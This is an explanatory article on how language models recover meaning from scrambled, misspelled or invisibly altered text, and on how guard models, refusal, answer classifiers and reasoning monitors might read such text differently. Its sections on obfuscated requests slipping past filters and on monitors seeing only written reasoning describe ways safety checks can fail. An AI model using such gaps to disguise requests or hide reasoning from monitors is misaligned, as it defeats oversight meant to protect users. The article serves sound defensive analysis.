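# Do language models silently repair corrupted text, and what does that mean for safety filtering?

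## Corrupted text, language models and safety filters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Much of what people type to them contains corrupted text, meaning text whose characters differ from what the writer meant or from standard spelling. People drop letters, hit neighbouring keys, paste in pages from bad scans and occasionally garble words on purpose. Models often answer as though nothing were wrong. Repair is the recovery of the intended words or meaning from corrupted text, and it is silent when the reader, human or machine, does not report it.

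Language models can repair even heavily scrambled text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, shuffled the letters inside the words of a school exercise about the fibre needed for a robe. The last line, "How many bolts in total does it take?", became "wHo amny lotbs in ttlao osde it eakt?" The model still gave the right answer, 3.

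Suppose the company running the chatbot had put a safety filter in front of it, a program that examines each request and blocks the dangerous ones. The correct answer is good evidence that the model read "lotbs" as "bolts", but it is no evidence of how the filter read it. The filter may have had only a jumble of letters to judge. This doesn't matter when the question is about a robe. But if two programs can interpret the same text differently, a model might understand a disguised harmful request that the filter misses.

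### Kinds of corruption

Researchers have no agreed definition of a misspelling. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, found schemes that sort misspellings by how the word looks, how someone produced the data, or what the writer intended. One scheme has three categories and another has fourteen. Intention matters for safety. Most typos are accidents, but some people add letters to "wow" for emphasis, and others misspell a word so that a moderation tool will not catch it. This deliberate concealment is called obfuscation. A program receives only the characters, which can be the same whether the misspelling is accidental or deliberate, so it is more useful here to sort corruption by what it does to the information in the text.

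Reordering a word's letters destroys very little information. Swapping two neighbours turns "nice" into "ncie", and scrambling the middle of a word turns "absolute" into "alusobte". Every letter is still present, so anyone who knows the vocabulary can look for the word that fits. Usually only one does, though "form" and "from" share the same letters.

Changed or missing letters do more damage. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, simulated keyboard slips and produced questions such as "when does the cannes film festival takr place". The reader has to supply the "e" of "take" from the shape of the word and the rest of the sentence. A slip that produces another real word is worse, because nothing in the string marks the error. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language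 model, describes native speakers trying altered questions on an earlier version. The model recovered the intent almost every time, except where one real word had replaced another.

Unicode assigns a number to each character in the world's scripts. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical on a screen but have different numbers, so swapping one for the other in an English word changes what a program receives without changing what a person sees. Popular chatbots often recognise such swaps and restore the original character, according to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), but most of them failed on one look-alike of the digit 7 that people read easily.

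Unicode also includes invisible characters, many of them meant to control layout. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and format characters were usable as invisible characters when tested in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Other programs may display some of them. Invisible characters leave the message intact, but a program has to skip them to read it.

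Full encoding rewrites the whole message by a rule, such as a cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute. A reader who has the rule or can work it out can recover all the information, but hardly any of it is legible without the rule.

Zhuo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Reasoner, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning, a standard set of school mathematics problems. It solved 94.4% of them in clean form, 90.4% with the letters shuffled in every word of three letters or more, and 70.6% with three invisible characters after every visible one. When each of those words instead contained a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, the score fell to 16.0%. That last test is an extreme case, since ordinary typists make far fewer than four errors per word. The model's order of difficulty also differs from that of people, who find the fully shuffled version the hardest to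 read and the version with invisible characters no harder than the original.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. A common word such as "apple" usually has its own token. The scrambled "apepl" doesn't, and Zhuo and colleagues note that a tokenizer may cut it into "ap", "e" and "pl". The numbers for those pieces have no built-in connection with the number for "apple", so a typo that a person would barely notice completely changes the model's input at that point.

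How much a typo changes a model's input depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, uses the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". Tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be affected more by such typos, because the error breaks a familiar unit into unfamiliar fragments. Those that use smaller pieces split the misspelled word much as they split the correct one. A filter and a chatbot with different tokenizers may therefore split the same request into different pieces.

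According to *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of 68 small edits to text, most of the edits share this mismatch, in which a person reads the text as unchanged but the token sequence changes. Broken tokens don't explain every error, however. In Tran's records, models went from a right answer to a wrong one in some cases after a space was doubled, which lengthens the sequence, and in others after one easily confused word was swapped for another, which can leave the number of tokens the same.

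After tokenization, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, giving some positions more weight than others. A further calculation then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "pl" can thus encode that "ap" and "e" came just before it and that the sentence was about fruit. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for combining several tokens into a representation of one word. The model uses the vector from the last layer to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

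The vectors between the layers are the model's internal representations, or activations. Nobody sees them in ordinary use, but a researcher can test what information they contain by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. For example, a researcher might use a probe to recover the word "apple" from the activations halfway through the layers, even though the model never writes it.

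Many current models also write a passage of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model can therefore repair corrupted text in its activations or in the text it writes. Visible rewriting means writing out a clean version in the reasoning or the answer. The repair is still silent if the model never mentions that the original was damaged.

### Where the safety checks sit

A safety check can run at any of four points between a request and its answer. The earliest is a filter on the request, often a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a design in which a lightweight guard model assesses each request before it reaches the protected model and writes a short verdict, for instance that the text is unsafe and concerns violence. A fixed program then extracts the label from the verdict. Because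 the guard model is trained separately and is usually smaller, it may differ from the protected model in how well it repairs corrupted text.

Refusal is the protected model's own trained decision not to fulfil a request. The same network repairs the text and makes this decision, so whatever it has recovered is at least present when it decides.

A filter on the answer checks the model's own text, which is often clean even when the request was corrupted. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a change from judging requests and answers separately to judging them together with a single classifier, because an answer that looks harmless alone may look harmful beside the request. To save computing, a probe on the protected model's activations screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifiers. The probe can use any repair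 the model has already made to the corrupted text.

The last place to check is the model's reasoning. A monitor is any person or program that examines a model's inputs, reasoning or outputs to detect problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that examines the model's chain of thought, its actions and the conversation, and can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs in parallel with the model's work, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. It can also examine only the reasoning that the model writes down, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its reasoning.

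Companies layer these checks, and the order matters. In OpenAI's misuse monitoring, fast classifiers look at every conversation, and a slower model trained to reason about safety rules examines what any of them flags. This saves resources, since a reasoning classifier can take a lot of time and computing, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. But if every fast classifier misreads a text and fails to flag it, the text never reaches the slower model, which is better at reading it.

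An experiment with uncorrupted requests illustrates how far safety can depend on the first check. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test of a filter called Jev on 720 prompts labelled harmful. The model answered 527 of them without the filter and 17 with it. Jev blocked 698 before they reached the model.

### False positives and false negatives

A filter can be wrong in two ways. It makes a false positive when it flags something safe, and a false negative when it passes something unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a test of guard models, defines the two rates as follows:

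- false positive rate = safe items labelled unsafe ÷ all safe items
- false negative rate = unsafe items labelled safe ÷ all unsafe items

TRACE treats the request, the reasoning and the answer separately because a guard model may do well on one and badly on another.

Making a given filter stricter usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. Jev did well on the harmful prompts but also blocked 24 safe ones at the input. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic describes deliberately choosing a strict filter. It launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. After it retrained the classifier, these diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. OpenAI likewise warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate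 work.

Corrupted text makes it harder to balance catching harmful requests against allowing harmless ones, because most of it comes from people who type badly or in a hurry. A filter that blocked everything that looks garbled would catch nearly all obfuscation, but it would be useless because it would block these people too. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two guard models on encoded requests and ran harmless requests through the same encodings for comparison. Without that comparison, it would be impossible to tell whether a guard model was reacting to the content or to the odd formatting.

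### The worry as four claims

The worry about silent repair is really a chain of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The recovery claim is that the model gets the intended meaning out of the corrupted text, as in the robe problem. People do something similar. One account is that they use noisy-channel inference, weighing how plausible each possible message is against how easily it could have been garbled into what they received. A model may recover only part of the intended meaning, or arrive at the wrong one.

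According to the silence claim, the model repairs corrupted text without saying so. This can cause problems even when nobody intends harm. If a misspelling has more than one plausible correction, silently choosing one can change the request. The Jais developers built 20,000 training examples to teach their model when to ask instead of guessing. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports a related problem in models that process both images and text. When asked to transcribe a page with a typo, they often output the word they expect instead of the one printed there. For safety, silence matters mainly to whoever examines the model's reasoning or answer, because a filter on the request finishes before the model writes anything.

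The claim about checks has two versions, and Zhang and colleagues built their study around the difference. A guard model may never recover the harmful content, or it may recover the content and still return "safe". These failures need different remedies, because more training on verdicts can help only a guard model that already represents the content. The protected model's refusal can fail in the same two ways.

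The last claim is that normalization, the obvious remedy, does not close the gap. Normalization converts text to a standard form before the filter examines it. Sperduti and Moreo point out that "labor" and "labour" are both correct, so no single standard form exists, and spell-checkers have wrongly flagged new words such as "agentic". These are reasons to doubt normalization in text processing generally, but they do not establish how well it works in front of a safety filter.

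Any of the four conditions can fail while the others hold. If the model cannot recover the meaning, it cannot fulfil the request as intended, even if the filter also misses it. If the model writes out a clean copy as it reasons, a monitor can read that copy and may catch what the request filter missed. A guard model may understand the corrupted text and block it, or the protected model may repair the request and then refuse. A simple cleaning step might solve the problem for one kind of corruption, such as invisible characters, but do little for another.

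Evidence for one claim also does not establish the next. Zhuo and colleagues showed recovery on mathematics problems, which there is no reason for a model to refuse or a filter to block. Zhang and colleagues measured guard models and state that their results are not evidence about the model behind the guard. A full demonstration would have to follow the same corrupted text through one system, from the request filter to the answer, with and without cleaning.

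## How people read damaged text

In September 2003 an email written in scrambled text spread across the internet. It claimed that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. The rest could be a total mess "and you can sitll raed it wouthit porbelm". The email attributed this finding to research at Cambridge University that nobody there had done. Most people could read the scrambled text, which made the claim persuasive.

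*The 'Cambridge email'*, a page by reading researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, identifies Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham as the closest real study. Rawlinson found that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding. In a letter to *New Scientist* 23 years later, he described a fast reader who noticed only four or five errors on a whole page of muddled text. That would be a remarkable case of silent repair, but it involves only one reader.

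The email was also unusually easy to read. Its rule leaves words of two or three letters unchanged, including most of the small grammatical words, such as "the" and "be", that show how a sentence is structured. In the sentence about the total mess, eight of the 15 words are intact. Most of the others have only neighbouring letters swapped, sound roughly like the original and do not spell another word. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit applied the same rule to news stories and got much harder text, including "ccunoil tax ineesacrs" for "council tax increases" and "magltheuansr" for "manslaughter". Some scrambled sentences can be read in more than one way. "The sprehas had ponits and patles" could be about sherpas with pitons and plates or shapers with points and pleats.

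### The cost of a swapped letter

In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, they swapped letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all words.

| Letters swapped | "problem" became | Words read per minute | Drop in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
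| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

Readers were slower because their eyes paused more often and for longer. They paused 10.4 times on a normal sentence and 13.0 times on one with swapped initial letters, and the average pause grew from 236 to 259 milliseconds. They answered comprehension questions accurately, yet half said there were a few words they had not understood. People can apparently get the point of a sentence without recovering every word. Rayner and colleagues think jumbled text disrupts reading more than they measured, because they left the short words intact.

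Replacing letters harms reading far more than moving them. In an earlier experiment by Rayner and Kaiser, which Rayner and colleagues summarise, reading time doubled when look-alike letters replaced internal ones, as in "pncblem" for "problem". It tripled when the internal replacements looked nothing like the originals, as in "prkylem", and quadrupled when dissimilar letters came at the beginning, as in "fyoblem". Comprehension also suffered, except with the internal look-alikes. The internal swaps of 2006 added only about 12% to reading time. This difference is good evidence that readers use a word's letters even when the order is wrong, because if they relied on context alone, it would hardly matter whether the word contained the right letters.

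Swapped letters disrupt reading less than substituted ones even before a reader looks directly at a word. People pick up some information about the next word while their eyes are still on the current one. Lee, Pagán and colleagues (2024) tested this effect with 100 skilled adult readers in *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*. The screen showed "mnokey" or "mrekey" in place of "monkey", and a computer put in the correct word as the reader's eyes moved towards it. Reading was disrupted less by "mnokey" than by "mrekey". Scores on spelling, vocabulary, memory and other tests made very little difference to this advantage, so tolerance of swapped letters seems to be common to skilled readers of English.

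Readers' tolerance for swapped letters does not extend to every language. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, Velan and Frost (2007) showed sentences very quickly, one word at a time, to people who spoke both Hebrew and English, and asked them to reproduce what they had seen. Swapped letters had little effect in English, but the same people did much worse on the altered words in Hebrew. Velan and Frost attribute the difference to how the two vocabularies are organised, and suggest that a theory of reading built on English may not hold for other alphabets.

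### Reading as inference from noisy evidence

*Reading through a noisy channel* (Norris and Kinoshita, 2012) offers an explanation of why letter order matters less than letter identity, and why it matters less in English than in Hebrew, without assuming any special mechanism for spelling. In this account, people represent a word as a plain sequence of letters, as a dictionary does. Readers are flexible about spelling because the early stages of vision supply uncertain evidence about which letters are there, what order they are in and whether a particular letter is present at all. A "noisy channel" is any connection that may alter a message on its way, and here the channel is the reader's own visual system.

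Evidence builds up over a fraction of a second, and a fast reader stops as soon as one word is clearly the best candidate. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where Norris worked on the model, gives the example of a reader who has made out the letters of "read" but cannot yet tell whether they spell "read" or "raed". Only one of those is a word, so there is no point in waiting for more evidence. (The example is a simplification, because readers almost certainly don't identify all the letters before they start to work out the order.)

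Norris and Kinoshita turned the idea into a computer model that reproduces how people perform in English, French and Dutch when deciding whether strings of letters are words. The model also identifies the words in the Cambridge email correctly. It even recovers "important" from "iprmoetnt", which reordering the letters can't do because the email has an "e" in place of the "a". Yet it still classifies "raed" as a nonword. Recovering a word and detecting that something is wrong with it are therefore separate abilities, and a reader could do both or only recover the word.

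The Hebrew results fit this account better than they first appear to. Many Hebrew words are built on a root of three consonants, and *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task* describes the argument that readers of Hebrew and Arabic need firm evidence of letter order because a small change could lead them to the wrong root. If so, Hebrew readers should be more tolerant of swapped letters when they don't have to identify a word. In *Transposed-letter priming effect in Hebrew in the same-different task*, Kinoshita, Norris and Siegelman asked them only to judge whether two strings matched, and flashing a string with swapped letters beforehand helped them. Hebrew readers may register letter order no better than other readers do, but have more real words to confuse.

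### Weighing the message against the error

The same reasoning works for whole sentences, where the noise can include the writer's slips as well as the reader's. It has a compact mathematical form, known as Bayes' rule:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

P stands for probability, the upright bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(intended), is the probability of a message before anyone reads the sentence. The likelihood, P(perceived | intended), is the chance that this message would reach the reader in the form the reader perceived. To apply the rule, one multiplies the two for each candidate message, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 100%.

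"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that a candle received a girl. The writer might have meant that, or might have dropped a "to" from "The mother gave the candle to the daughter". The table below shows the arithmetic using only invented numbers. In this example, the plausible message is 500 times more likely than the literal one before the sentence is read, a writer drops a "to" once in 100 sentences and inserts a stray one once in 1,000, and a sentence has a 0.99 chance of arriving without an error.

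| The reader sees | The writer meant | Prior weight | Likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gave the candle the daughter | gave the candle **to** the daughter | 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 83% |
| gave the candle the daughter | exactly that | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 17% |
| gave the daughter to the candle | gave the daughter the candle | 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 34% |
| gave the daughter to the candle | exactly that | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 66% |

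The two sentences are equally absurd, and adding or removing one small word would fix either. Readers favor the repaired reading in the first case but not the second only because writers accidentally drop words more often than they insert them. One reason to expect this imbalance is that a writer can drop only one of the few words in the sentence but could insert any word in the language.

The rule's predictions change with the invented numbers. If writers dropped "to" twice as often, the probability of the repaired reading of the first sentence would rise from 83% to 91%. If absurd messages were more common, so that the plausible one was only 100 times as likely as the absurd one, it would fall to about 50%. If a repair required both a dropped and an inserted word, the two small probabilities would multiply, and the repaired reading would have a probability of about 0.5%.

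*Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation* (Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, 2013) tested these predictions on people. Participants read implausible sentences and answered questions such as "Did the daughter receive something?" A "yes" to the candle sentence meant that the reader had repaired it. According to the summary in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (Bader and Meng, 2025), about half the answers were literal when the sentence lacked a "to", and about 60% were when it had an extra one. For plausible versions, the figure was close to 100%. The gap between dropped and inserted words is real but much smaller than in the invented example. People rarely made repairs that needed two changes. MIT News reports that they took sentences such as "Onto the cat jumped a table" literally about 97% of the time.

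People also repaired more when the experiment contained many errors, and less when it contained many absurd sentences. In *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025) repeated the first of these tests with 40 healthy adults. Half of them also read sentences with obvious slips, such as "in the time of nick", and made more repairs than those who read clean ones. The researchers then compared 19 healthy people with 28 people of similar age who had aphasia, a language impairment, after a stroke. Those with aphasia repaired implausible sentences more often, even after the researchers accounted for their greater tendency to guess. This may be because people who often mishear, misread or misspeak come to expect more errors. It was unclear from the results whether people with aphasia also adjust to how many errors they encounter, as healthy adults do.

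### Do repairs follow the errors people really make?

Most of this work tested only the direction of an effect. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, tested whether the likelihoods readers assign to errors match how often people make them. They used agreement errors such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed", where the writer may have meant "is" or "gifts". Several gifts for several kids is a slightly more likely situation than one gift for all of them, which favours changing the noun, but people get the verb wrong more often, which favours changing the verb. In "The rug under the chairs are handmade", both considerations favour changing the verb.

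In the first of two studies, 99 people had to correct each sentence in whatever way they thought the writer intended. In the second, 120 people could also tick a box to say that no edit was needed. A separate group rated how likely someone would be to say each correct version, which supplied the priors. Qian and Levy then fitted this formula to the corrections:

P(error | sentence) ∝ P(error | intended message) × P(intended message)^α

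The formula adds only an exponent, α, to the earlier rule. The exponent captures how heavily readers weigh the prior, and a value of 0 would mean that they ignore it. The formula predicted the corrections better than versions that used only the prior, only the error rates, or error rates that didn't account for sentence structure.

Qian and Levy compared the fitted error rates with real ones from three earlier experiments on speaking and writing, and the two sets matched closely. Verb errors were the most common kind in both, which counts against the simpler idea that readers look for the smallest possible change. Adding an "s" to "gift" is a smaller edit than turning "are" into "is", but people usually changed the verb. The one clear mismatch was in sentences where both nouns should have been singular. Speakers get those wrong less than 1% of the time, so readers have few chances to learn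 what the errors look like.

The weight on the prior, α, is less certain. Its best value was about 4.1, whereas perfectly calibrated readers and perfectly measured priors would give a value near 1. People may rely too much on plausibility, or the ratings, which came from only 14 usable participants, may have measured it poorly. When Qian and Levy took the priors from GPT-2, an early language model, α was 0.56, though the other conclusions held. The difference suggests that the exact value depends more on how the priors are measured than on the reader. The study also covers only one kind of grammatical error, and its participants knew that their job was to fix mistakes.

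### Comprehension or afterthought?

A reader who says that the daughter received something may have understood the sentence that way from the start, or may have understood it literally, decided it was a slip, and answered according to what the writer probably meant. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, point out that Gibson and colleagues' questions cannot distinguish these two cases. The difference matters for silent repair because in the second case the reader noticed the damage.

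A third possibility is that readers misread the words. Fang (2023), in the master's thesis *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)’s Noisy-Channel Inference*, argues that this could explain many of the non-literal answers. In Gibson's theory, readers perceive the sentence accurately and then reason about what its producer intended. But the participants read clear text with no speaker, conversation or interference, so Fang considers the task neither noisy nor communicative. Misreading would fit more naturally with an earlier theory by Levy, in which the uncertainty lies in the reader's own perception.

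Bader and Meng had previously argued that some misinterpretations arise after comprehension, from the demands of the task. In 2025 they gave 36 German speakers implausible sentences and had them answer a yes-no question about each one before correcting it. For sentences like "The bone ate the dachshund", people mostly answered the question according to the literal meaning, but when they corrected the sentences, they swapped the nouns 78% of the time.

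Bader and Meng think a single inference can explain both responses, despite this apparent evidence against it, provided the prior changes with the task. Participants in a psychology experiment may suspect that a strange sentence is there on purpose, and so treat its strange meaning as possible. An instruction to correct the sentence rules that out. Their ideas about which errors are likely could stay the same in both tasks.

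Their other result supports this. German marks subject and object with different articles, "der" and "den", so the object can come first, though it rarely does. When an implausible sentence had this rarer order, swapping the two articles would give it both a sensible meaning and a common structure. Literal answers fell to 53.9% for these sentences. Bader and Meng conclude that rational inference plays a part, but allow that hasty reading and memory failures may contribute too.

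Some evidence of inference comes from studies without such questions. Huang and Staub cite work by Keshev and Meltzer-Asscher in which Hebrew readers seemed to see agreement errors in correct sentences when the correct reading required a very unusual structure, though nothing in the task invited them to. So readers probably weigh plausibility against error to some extent while they read. But the figure of about one half in Gibson and colleagues' experiment measures how often people answered according to the repaired sentence, so it doesn't show how many failed to notice that "to" was missing.

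### Repairs that people do not notice

Asking people to find errors gives better evidence of what they notice. Huang and Staub open their review with a paragraph from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, into which they put a doubled "the", a missing "to" and "him help" in place of "help him". They expect many skilled readers to miss at least one. They also describe a more controlled test, in which Mirault and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge quickly whether five-word French sentences were grammatical. People made errors on 12% to 16% of sentences such as "The white was cat big", which becomes correct if two neighbouring words change places. The error rate was about 3% for sentences such as "The white was cat slowly", which no such swap can fix. Readers overlooked the fault mainly when a swap would have made the sentence grammatical, so carelessness about grammar alone does not explain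 their errors.

Mirault and colleagues suggest that readers process several words at once and may recognise "cat" before "was". Huang and Staub doubt this because parallel reading should make people linger on the word before a rare word, and most carefully controlled experiments have found no such effect. Inattention alone doesn't explain the missed errors either, since people miss them even when they see one sentence at a time and know to look for mistakes. Huang and Staub's *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading* found that readers also miss swapped words in a more natural reading task.

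Their eye-tracking results are harder to explain. Skilled readers look directly at most words and usually slow down or look back almost as soon as they reach one that doesn't fit. But when they fail to notice an omitted, repeated or swapped word, their eye movements generally show no sign that the error registered. If the mind perceives the error and then corrects it, as in Gibson's theory, the correction must happen too fast for readers to notice it or for their eye movements to change. Otherwise, the mind never perceived the error, which is closer to Fang's view.

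Readers in Rayner and colleagues' study slowed down for every kind of letter swap, although Davis notes that people are quite often unaware of such misspellings. An eye tracker could therefore detect some repairs that the reader would never report, but it might detect nothing when a reader misses a "to". Roger Levy, in Medical Xpress' *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life* (2013), describes error correction as a constant part of understanding sentences and adds that "most of the time we don't even notice it". The evidence for missed words and letters supports him, although nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary life.

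Unnoticed repair usually recovers the intended message, but it can also produce the wrong one. *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* (Van Os, Kray and Demberg, 2021) gives the example of "He buys the bar", which a listener in a noisy room may hear as "He buys the car". The two words sound alike, so when noise makes it unclear which was said, the listener hears the more likely purchase.

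In their own experiment, younger and older Germans listened to sentences in quiet and against a babble of voices. Mishearing depended on how clearly they could hear the critical sound, and most wrong answers resembled the spoken word rather than just fitting the rest of the sentence. Listeners were therefore still using the sound, much as the readers studied by Rayner and colleagues still used the letters.

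People can be highly confident that they heard a word nobody said, which researchers call "false hearing", so their confidence doesn't show whether they heard the word or filled it in. In earlier experiments that Van Os and colleagues review, listeners heard "The shepherd watched his sheath" with noise over the last word. Older adults were more likely than younger ones to report the expected word, "sheep", and were more confident when they did. They were also better at identifying the last word when it was the expected one. Van Os and colleagues suggest that older listeners have stronger expectations because they have more experience of language, and that some hearing loss gives them reason to trust the sound less.

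## How much damaged text language models recover

A model can answer a damaged question correctly because it recovered the exact words, guessed them from the rest of the sentence, or knew enough about the task to answer without the damaged part. In the robe problem, anyone who understands "2", "half that much" and "in total" can get to 3 without knowing that "lotbs" means "bolts". But the model first wrote out the whole problem with "bolts" spelled correctly, which is better evidence of recovery than the correct answer.

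The difference matters for safety because a model that relies on guessing can do well on questions where the damaged words barely affect the answer, yet fail on a request whose meaning depends on one unexpected word.

### Recovery, guessing and prior knowledge

*Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) tested whether language models could recover a damaged word, both on its own and in a sentence. Some of the damage imitated typos, and some produced a word that sounded or looked like the original. A model that restores an isolated word must have used its letters, because it has no context to guess from. The leading commercial models of the time, including GPT-4, did as well as people or better. Open models, which anyone can download, did worse than people, especially on words altered to look like the original.

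The reverse test keeps the sentence and blanks out the damaged word. If a model can fill the blank correctly, its success with the damaged word in place is only weak evidence that it used the letters.

Prior knowledge is harder to rule out, because most of the tests in this field are public and a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. On multiple-choice tests, a model that understands nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Marking can also mislead. Suppose a marking program checks only the last piece of code in each answer. A model that writes several pieces for a clean question, but only one for a question full of typos, could then score higher on the damaged version without reading it any better.

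Asking models to restore the text avoids some of these problems. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) had models restore scrambled sentences and, in a separate test, answer questions about scrambled passages. They measured the restorations by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. GPT-4 reduced this distance by 95% even when every letter in each word was out of place, so a sentence 40 changes away from the original would end up about two away. Several powerful models could read words whose first and last letters stayed in place, but only GPT-4 handled fully scrambled words almost perfectly.

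### School mathematics with damaged words

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether models can use the text they recover. They damaged school mathematics problems from a public set called GSM8K but left the instruction before each problem intact. They did not apply typos or shuffling to numbers or to words of one or two letters, such as "of" and "is". Shuffling could move any letter, including the first and last. Each word with typos had one deletion, one substitution, one swap and one insertion.

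The table gives the percentage of problems that three of the models solved. Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an optional reasoning mode, which was off for these figures.

| Damage | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| 30% of eligible words shuffled | 91.9 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| All eligible words shuffled | 90.4 | 40.7 | 35.8 |
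| Four errors in 30% of eligible words | 74.8 | 48.2 | 62.5 |
| Four errors in all eligible words | 16.0 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| One invisible character after each visible one | 88.5 | 43.4 | 10.0 |
| Three invisible characters after each visible one | 70.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The three models score within a point of each other on clean problems but can be almost 80 points apart on damaged ones, so a model's ordinary test score gives little idea of how much damaged text it can read. The ranking also changes with the kind of damage. Llama did better than Qwen on problems with typos in 30% of the words but much worse on problems with invisible characters.

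With four typos in every eligible word but the numbers intact, Llama scored 6.9% and Qwen 1.1%, so these models could rarely work out the answers from the numbers alone or recognise familiar problems by them. DeepSeek-Reasoner's 90.4% on fully shuffled problems must therefore depend largely on reading the shuffled words. This check on prior knowledge is imperfect because a shuffled problem gives a model more to recognise than one full of typos.

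Together, the four kinds of typing error eliminated almost all accuracy, but none lowered it by more than 40% by itself. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least. A reader can often work around one error in a word by using the remaining letters, but each further error makes those letters less reliable.

Larger models generally did better on damaged text. When Zhuo and colleagues shuffled every eligible word, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), solved 0.8% of the problems, and the largest, with 235 billion, solved 71.6%. But with one invisible character after each visible one, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 11.7%, lower than the 8-billion-parameter model's 18.8%.

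*LANTERN* (2026) tested other open models and found no clear link between size and resistance to typos. On a test of multi-step reasoning, Phi-4 lost the most accuracy, while smaller models improved slightly. Typos are unlikely to make a model read better, so some of the variation is probably due to chance. Size probably helps most with heavy damage, where the differences are too large to be due to chance.

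### Broken tokens and wrong letters

A typo changes both a word's letters and how the tokenizer splits it. Zhuo and colleagues separated the two effects by leaving the text clean and changing only how it was split. When they made every character its own token, Qwen3-30B's score fell from 94.1% to 91.4% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Splitting each word at a random point lowered each model's score by less than one percentage point. The answers contained no mention of the strange tokens and no attempt to put them back together.

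The smallest Qwen3 model was much less robust. Its score dropped from 58.9% to 24.0% when it received the text one character at a time. A small model may therefore have trouble with broken tokens even when every letter is correct.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers collected questions that four open models had answered correctly, then added typos. The more the typos broke up the tokens, the more likely a model was to switch to a wrong answer, even after the researchers controlled for the extra length.

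The two results are compatible if wrong letters cause most of the harm. Zhuo and colleagues broke up words that were still spelled correctly, whereas in the other study more broken tokens usually meant more misspelled words. One of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons also suggests this. Scanner-style errors broke up more tokens than keyboard slips or swapped letters, but barely affected the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers attribute this to the familiar patterns in the fragments that scanning errors produce, so they regard broken tokens as necessary but not sufficient for the harm.

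### Why shuffling is easier to undo

A reader has more to guess when letters are missing or wrong than when they are only out of order. If "cat" is reordered as "cta", it could be "cat" or "act". If the vowel is missing, "ct" could be "cat", "cot", "cut" or "act". If one letter is wrong, "cet" could be "cat", "cot", "cut", "bet", "get", "jet", "let" or several other words, because the reader doesn't know which letter is wrong. Longer words leave fewer candidates, but missing or wrong letters still leave more than reordered ones.

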